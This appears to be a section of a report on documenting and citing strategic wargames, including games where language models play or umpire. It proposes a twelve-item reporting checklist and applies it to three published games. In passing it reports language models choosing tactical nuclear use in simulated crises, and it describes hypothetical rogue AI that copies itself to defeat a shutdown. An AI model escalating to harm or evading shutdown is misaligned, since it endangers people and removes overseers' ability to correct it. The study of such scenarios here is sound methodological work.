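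An earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), which League and Dawson also cite, had five models each run a world of eight simulated countries. All five showed some escalation, but nuclear use was rare, far below the 95 per cent in the later study. Readers who know only that both studies found escalation would miss this difference. The studies used different models, numbers of countries and available moves, so the gap could have several causes.

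Being able to run many games quickly also gives researchers a new reason to report the ones they discard. Somebody who can play a hundred games in a morning can also try twenty wordings of the instructions and publish the one that produces a war. When a game with human players is abandoned, annoyed participants may mention it, but nobody outside a laboratory will notice a deleted batch of model games. League and Dawson reported the two versions in which the crisis stayed under control. If they had published only the third, it would have looked like further confirmation of Payne.

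Running a game more times makes the measured rate more precise, but the rate still describes only one version of one model under one set of instructions. After a thousand games, researchers may know almost exactly how often that model uses nuclear weapons without knowing how often a government would. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* quotes Payne's condition for using such simulations, that researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. A government that intends to take advice from a particular model needs less calibration, because it has reason to know how that model behaves in a crisis even if people would behave differently.

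### The case against counting

Many professional wargamers distrust tallies of outcomes because they share the Hoover Institution's view that a game's value lies in the choices players make. At the US Naval War College's 2022 forum, Pete Pellegrino said that people who focus on the results of adjudication instead of the players' decisions have their eye on "the wrong ball". Pauly, who had counted nuclear decisions across many games, warned against using game outcomes to make predictions.

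They reason that an adjudicated outcome combines the players' choices with the umpire's beliefs, the rules and sometimes a die roll. A fleet may survive because its commander dispersed it or because of a lucky roll. The commander's reasons are useful in either case, since another officer can consider whether they would hold in a real war. Two games may also end the same way for unrelated reasons. If one president gives way because she doubts her generals and another because an ally has deserted him, "the United States backed down in two games" combines two different lessons.

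People may also repeat a game's numbers without the conditions attached to them. The CSIS team explained at length that its results weren't projections, but newspapers still reported a winner. Organizers can avoid having percentages misquoted by not publishing them.

Those who count can reply that a tally describes the games played and isn't a forecast. "China won two of 24 games" is a claim about play, and readers who treat it as a probability of Chinese victory misread it. Refusing to count doesn't prevent that mistake, because organizers who avoid numbers still write "usually" and "in most games", which are also counts but can't be checked. League and Dawson go further and want analytic games to work like experiments, with controls and enough runs to test a hypothesis. By their account, most of the games labeled analytic that they reviewed fall short, partly because games with human players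 are expensive and hard to control.

The strength of the objection depends on who or what decides the ending. It is strongest for games like the AI Futures exercise, which relies on dice and a facilitator's rulings, and weaker for SIGNAL, where the players' moves, under fixed rules, determine whether a game goes nuclear. For the invasion game, it applies to who won but less to findings such as the share of American aircraft lost on the ground, about 90 per cent. The rules and missile data built into the game largely produce that result, and Cancian and colleagues warn against confusing insights from play with insights from the modelling.

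Reporting players' reasons instead of counting outcomes still requires someone to code them, and that is harder than establishing whether a team used a nuclear weapon, which is fairly easy. Burns and colleagues, in their account of Pauly's talk, write in one place that players held back mostly out of concern for deterrence, practicality and reputation, and in another that they often cited ethics. One member of the audience thought players simply didn't want their colleagues to see them as warmongers.

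Organizers can also count decisions, which answers much of the objection. In the invented series, the group could go back to the 13 games with a hostile AI and record whether the company noticed a warning sign, whether it told the government and what reason it gave. The company might have noticed a sign in nine games and kept quiet in seven of those, five times because it feared losing its lead to a rival. Dice didn't decide those choices, so a reader who thinks hostile AI is very unlikely could still learn something from them about companies.

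## Standards for documenting methods and limitations

Cancian and colleagues weren't required to document their 24 invasion games so fully. Several bodies have advised organizers on what a game report should contain, but they haven't agreed on a common standard, and almost none of the advice is compulsory. The organizers of a game about advanced AI can publish its lessons without reporting how many times it was run, who played or what the rules were.

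### The Pentagon's missing standard

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 20 months examining how the Department of Defense runs analytic wargames. Its report, *Defense Analysis* (2023), draws on more than 50 organizations, including outside contractors. Officials named ten guides to good wargaming, including the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook and three books by private authors. The auditors found that the ten guides share 13 principles covering design, play, documentation and analysis. Officials generally accepted these principles as basic, so disagreement about good practice was not the main problem.

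GAO auditors found that organizations often couldn't learn from one another's games. The Joint Staff kept a repository of wargames, but most sponsors could choose whether to contribute, and only those who took money from a special incentive fund had to. Some officials had never heard of the repository, and others wrongly thought it had closed. One complaint among those who didn't upload their games was that the repository lacked consistent reporting standards. According to GAO, some results went "completely unrecorded", and officials couldn't effectively compare all the games on one adversary or scenario.

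GAO's third recommendation was a department-wide approach to sharing wargame data, including at least "requirements or standards for reporting wargame data". The department agreed and funded a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government. In autumn 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open and said that by December 2025 the department had given no update on the study. GAO had closed three of its ten recommendations, all three about education and qualifications for wargamers. The Navy, for instance, now has formal requirements for the people who direct, develop and analyse its games.

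A February 2022 memorandum from the deputy secretary of defense comes closest to a general rule. It says that analysis presented to the department's most senior leaders, including analysis from wargames, should be transparent, robust and well designed. But an organizer could sincerely call a report transparent without saying how many times the game was run. The memorandum also doesn't cover games run by think tanks, universities or AI companies unless the department uses them.

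In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, Eric Heginbotham, one of the researchers behind the CSIS invasion games, said that if the public is going to hear "tidbits" from games, "it would be good if the games themselves had some explanation". He also wanted Pentagon wargamers to have access to each game's structure, rules and outcomes as well as its lessons.

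### What the handbooks ask for

*The Structure of Wargaming*, a two-page document from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, is the shortest guide and has one of the strictest rules, that findings must rest on data from the game. Under this rule, the Intelligence Rising team would have to present the three insights based on published research and real events as background, not as findings.

The rule has a gap because a facilitator's rulings are also data from the game. If the facilitator decides that every shutdown fails, the finding that shutdowns fail would satisfy the rule. The Air Force Wargaming Institute partly closes the gap with other requirements. Organizers should record what players did, why they did it and what resulted. The report should explain the decisions that shaped the game's design, play and analysis, and address counter-arguments to its findings.

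NATO Allied Command Transformation, whose handbook has a chapter on analysis and reporting, considers it critical to record the results of players' moves, and the reasoning behind those results, in every wargame. It expects fuller reports from analytic games than from learning games. But the handbook isn't an official NATO publication, and the command offers it as a starting point for beginners.

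The command also says that nobody can reproduce a wargame exactly, because different people will make different decisions. Game organizers therefore describe a run so that readers can work out what produced the result, and so that other organizers can change one part and see what happens. They can't expect others to repeat the run and get the same result, as a chemist would with an experiment.

A Military Operations Research Society (MORS) working group, chaired by Stephen Downes-Martin, set the condition that reporting be "honest and complete." These are separate requirements. Organizers who abandon three games and describe the other 20 accurately may be honest, but their report isn't complete. Taken literally, though, completeness has no limit, and a full account of Intelligence Rising's almost 200 hours of play would be too long to read. Elsewhere, Downes-Martin and colleagues more practically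 ask organizers to state all their assumptions, citations and expert advice in the final product. They call their definitions necessary but insufficient, and a working group can't compel anybody to follow them.

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) divides a wargame into ten elements and examines how each can go wrong. The elements include analysis and the audience, so a game can fail after play ends. But Weuve and colleagues define a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, and they allow that one objective might be to win support for a military doctrine. A game built for that purpose could therefore count as healthy even if its organizers reported only the favourable parts. Weuve and colleagues recognise that a healthy game may have "noxious side effects" and ask designers and sponsors to watch for them. A reporting standard needs a test that doesn't depend on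 what the sponsor wanted, such as whether an outside reader can tell from the report what happened.

Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter extended this work to games about cyberattacks in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021). They observe that readers of reports on these games often understand neither cyber operations nor wargaming. Because experts have no agreed data on what cyber weapons do, Kollars and Schechter advise organizers to be honest about a game's limits and open about how adjudicators decide the effects of an attack.

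The US Naval War College ran a game about critical infrastructure in 2017 and again in 2019. Between the two runs, the technology, the protocols and some of the organizations changed, and banks and other financial firms moved quickly to cloud computing. A report that pooled the runs would have combined play in two different settings. AI changes at least as fast, so the organizers of a long series of AI games should say when they wrote each version of the briefing and which runs used it.

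### Safety cases for games that use language models

The most demanding proposal concerns games in which a language model plays, umpires or writes up the lessons. In *Position*, Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and an auditable one can be checked by somebody else. Both also contributed to *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames.

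Matlin and Riedl name five failure modes, two of which bear directly on reporting. In decision laundering, a choice gains authority because it seems to come from a neutral exercise. Adjudication opacity means that people can't see why the umpire ruled as it did. The other three are role collapse, escalation through adjudication and failure of strategic imagination. The underlying worry is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what counts as having happened.

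Suppose a model umpires the runaway AI game and writes, "The ministers cut the power, but the system has already copied itself." Asked for lessons, it adds, "Shutdowns come too late." An official then cites the game as a reason to abandon shutdown plans. Neither the ministers' moves nor the game's rules produced that lesson.

*Institutional Red-Teaming*, a paper about the rules under which groups of AI systems operate, offers a template that organizers could adapt. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) gives a safety case five parts: hazard, claims, evidence, defeaters and monitoring obligations. For the model umpire, they might read:

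- **Hazard:** a ministry changes its shutdown plans because of an outcome the model invented.
- **Claim:** the model's rulings are good enough for choosing which questions about shutdowns to study next.
- **Evidence:** three engineers rule on the same 50 moves without seeing the model's rulings, and the organizers publish how often they agree.
- **Defeater** (a fact that would undermine the claim): the model rules differently when somebody rewords an order without changing its meaning.
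- **Monitoring:** the organizers repeat the comparison whenever they change the model or its instructions.

This claim is deliberately modest. A safety case for using the same rulings to write shutdown law would need far stronger evidence, perhaps from tests on real data centres.

The demand goes too far if taken strictly. An official who hears a good idea in a game with a model can assess the idea directly, without a safety case for the model. Organizers do need a safety case when their conclusion depends on how the model behaved, for example when they report how often a shutdown failed. Human facilitators can be just as opaque as models. Nobody has published the reasons for most of the rulings in Intelligence Rising. Organizers could also test a model's rulings by running the same move a hundred times, which is impractical with a human umpire.

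Matlin and Riedl think wargames should for now be used to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. A game can expose a model's failures, but a model that completes a game without failing may still be unsafe.

### A checklist from medical simulation

Medicine has gone further than wargaming in standardising reports. Its researchers use simulated patients, wards and emergencies to train staff and study how they work. CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, and STROBE is its counterpart for observational studies. In 2016 Adam Cheng, David Kessler and colleagues adapted both for simulation studies in *Reporting Guidelines for Health Care Simulation Research*, published in four simulation journals.

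Cheng and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts, held a consensus meeting, and extended 11 items in CONSORT and 10 in STROBE. They also listed what researchers should describe about a simulation, including how participants learned to use the simulator, what happened in the scenario, and who led the debrief, when and by what method. Much of this would apply directly to strategic games, where reports often mention a debrief but omit what the facilitator asked.

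The better evidence that such checklists work comes from CONSORT. A Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012) pooled 50 evaluations of trial reports. Articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on nearly every measure, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Some of the difference may also be due to stricter editors already working at those journals. Endorsement therefore probably improved reporting modestly. Many articles in endorsing journals still omitted basic information.

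Medical journals can send an article back, but most reports on AI games come from think tanks and universities that publish their own work, so no journal editor reviews them first. Sponsors could fill that role by requiring a checklist in the contract, and funders could make it a condition of a grant. Legislators could ask any witness who cites a game for a completed checklist.

### Twelve items for a game report

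The table below condenses these proposals into one checklist. The items on runs and players also draw on what the CSIS and RAND teams published voluntarily.

| Item | What the report should state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The question, and whether the game was for learning or analysis | NATO Allied Command Transformation |
| 2. Interests | Who designed, ran, paid for and wrote up the game, and what they stood to gain | GAO |
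| 3. Runs | How many, when and with which version, including tests and abandoned runs | Cancian and colleagues; Atlantic Council |
| 4. Players | Number, real experience and roles, for each run | Smith and colleagues |
| 5. Premises | The scenario and each assumption the organizers fixed, with its source | Downes-Martin and colleagues |
| 6. Adjudication | Who or what decided results, and the reasons for important rulings | Atlantic Council; NATO Allied Command Transformation |
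| 7. Record | Who recorded players' actions, reasons and results, and what is missing | Air Force Wargaming Institute |
| 8. Debrief | Who led it, when, and what they asked | Cheng and colleagues |
| 9. Findings | The data from play behind each finding | Air Force Wargaming Institute |
| 10. Counter-evidence | Runs, remarks and explanations that go against each finding | Air Force Wargaming Institute |
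| 11. Limits | What the game can't show, and where its findings may not apply | Cheng and colleagues; Atlantic Council |
| 12. Use of AI | Model, version, instructions and outputs, with evidence that it suited the task | Matlin and Riedl |

Military officials told GAO's auditors about a game run by an aerospace contractor, after which the command wondered whether the company had used the game to promote systems it was selling. This example shows why the item on interests matters, though the auditors didn't propose the item in this form.

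### Three reports against the checklist

The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in November 2025 to see whether an AI system could convincingly play a hostile state. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis in which Russia anchors a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 countries played NATO, and ChatGPT played Russia. Afterwards the players and four named experts on Russia judged ChatGPT's behaviour coherent but too measured, with none of the sudden, disproportionate moves they associate with the Kremlin.

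Wolfe discloses a lot about the model's instructions, which included a penalty for escalation calculated as the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. This penalty is one likely reason the simulated Russia was so careful, as Wolfe points out. Wolfe also reports the model's mistakes. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that has no such zones, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

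But Wolfe doesn't publish the full prompt, the moves, the evaluation questions or the number of answers. The model is also uncertain, because "ChatGPT 4.0" could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The five turns cover about 24 hours in total in one place but about 24 hours each in an appendix, so readers don't know how fast the crisis moved. Wolfe also doesn't explain who decided whether moves such as Norway's attempt to board the platform succeeded.

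These gaps affect the findings. Wolfe writes that the AI's decisions reflected long-term strategic objectives, but later that it was unclear what outcome the AI was working towards. The transcript might show which description fits better. Wolfe also reports that the AI performed well at forcing the kind of difficult choices a human team would produce, but no human team played Russia for comparison. The limitations section covers the model and its prompt at length but doesn't mention that the game was played only once.

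The table applies the same checklist to RAND's Robot Insurgency and the Intelligence Rising study, whose methods earlier sections described.

| Item | Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Arctic game (Wolfe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 2. Interests | RAND ran and paid for it | Funders, clients and facilitators' backgrounds | Organizer named, funder not |
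| 3. Runs | Four; changes between them mentioned but not listed | 43; no table of endings | One |
| 4. Players | Seniority, by run | General description | Number and countries |
| 5. Premises | Scenario described | Relevant rules beside most themes | Scenario outlined; two later developments not described |
| 6. Adjudication | None in the procedure | Method, but few individual rulings | Not explained |
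| 7. Record | Notes, unpublished | 17 forms and memory, unpublished | All outputs recorded, unpublished |
| 8. Debrief | Brief description | Survey results left to another study | Sources of feedback, but not the questions |
| 9. Findings | Number of runs for 12 of 19 entries | Phrases such as "in most games" | Phrases such as "some participants" |
| 10. Counter-evidence | Some of the players' doubts | Rival explanations for some themes | Detailed criticism from players and experts |
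| 11. Limits | Stated | Stated unusually fully | Stated for the AI, not for the single run |
| 12. Use of AI | None described in play | None described in play | Product and parts of the prompt |

The items matter more in some games than in others, so adding up the entries to rank the reports would be a mistake. Adjudication, for example, is central to Intelligence Rising but minor in Robot Insurgency. The most useful additions would also differ by report. RAND could supply the missing run counts, and the Intelligence Rising team could add a table of endings. The George Mason institute could post the prompt and the model's moves, which it already has and which contain nobody's private opinions.

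### How to cite a game

Even a well-documented game needs a careful citation. In Q Radio's *AI willing to go nuclear in wargames, study finds*, a journalist who had never taken AI very seriously as a threat to humanity was no longer so sure. Part of the reason was a study suggesting that AI models are "more than willing to go nuclear in wargames". The study is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). A sentence or two can keep its runs, players and premises:

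Kenneth Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The simulations were in English and had fixed goals and a menu of moves that included nuclear weapons. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 simulations.

The result is still alarming, but readers now know which models played, so they can ask whether a government would use any of them. The revision drops "willing" because it describes a general attitude, whereas Payne observed moves in particular games. It also drops "wargames" because NATO Allied Command Transformation's definition requires people to make the decisions, so a game between models counts as a form of computer-assisted analysis.

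A report includes the premises because changing them might change the result, as a set objective seemed to do in League and Dawson's runs for War on the Rocks. The language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran everything in English and raises the question of whether the cultural associations of other languages could strengthen a model's restraint. A writer with room for only one premise should keep the one whose removal would change the result most.

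The writer's inferences belong in a separate sentence, such as "Governments should therefore test any model before asking it for advice in a crisis." Readers can then accept the result without accepting the advice. These games don't provide the evidence needed to support the journalist's larger worry about a threat to humanity.

The same approach works for games with human players, with two additions. The writer should state who the players were, because "ministers refused" means something very different from "junior analysts playing ministers refused". The writer should also use the past tense, since "ministers refuse" presents what happened in one game as a general truth. If the organizers don't report how many runs there were, the writer can say so in half a line, which helps readers judge how much weight to give the example.

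### Secrecy, candour, cost and reuse

Of organizers' four reasonable objections to publishing all this, secrecy is the hardest to answer, since military wargames are usually classified. But a standard doesn't require publication. The people GAO interviewed couldn't find reports they had clearance to read, and a common format would help them without revealing anything to the public. If someone cites a secret game in public, an independent reviewer with clearance could complete the checklist and publish only the safe entries. Some results, such as "We lost in 18 of 20 runs", could be useful to an enemy, in which case officials shouldn't use the game in a public argument either.

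Players may also speak less freely if they expect to read about themselves. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players already refuse to make decisions in wargames because they fear being judged. Most of the twelve items need no names or quotations, but players in small groups may still be identifiable. Wolfe lists the 12 participating countries and doesn't name the players, but credits one remark to the Latvian defence attaché, whom colleagues could easily identify. That remark, a correction about maritime law, was harmless, but one about an ally's unreliability would not have been. Organizers can tell players before the game what they will publish, and let them check any passage that might identify them.

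Some checklist items take much longer than others. Organizers could write down the number of runs, the players, the funders and the model's instructions in an afternoon, because they already know them. Linking each finding to its evidence and looking for counter-evidence can take weeks, especially if the analysts start with poor notes. Having the report in draft by the time of play, as the Air Force Wargaming Institute advises, would reduce the work. Organizers of small teaching games can skip most of the checklist, but it makes sense to keep at least the first five items in case somebody later wants to publish a claim based on the game.

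Finally, a published scenario is hard to reuse. Anyone who has read the Robot Insurgency report knows before the first turn that a rogue AI is behind the attack. Organizers who plan more runs can publish the number of runs, the players and the findings now and hold back the scenario until the series ends. They can deposit a dated copy with an archive so that outsiders can later check that nobody rewrote the scenario to fit the results. If the scenario is already public, organizers can ask each player whether they have read it and record the answer with the run. They might also learn something by comparing players who have read it with those who haven't, since real officials will have read about rogue AI before they have to deal with one.
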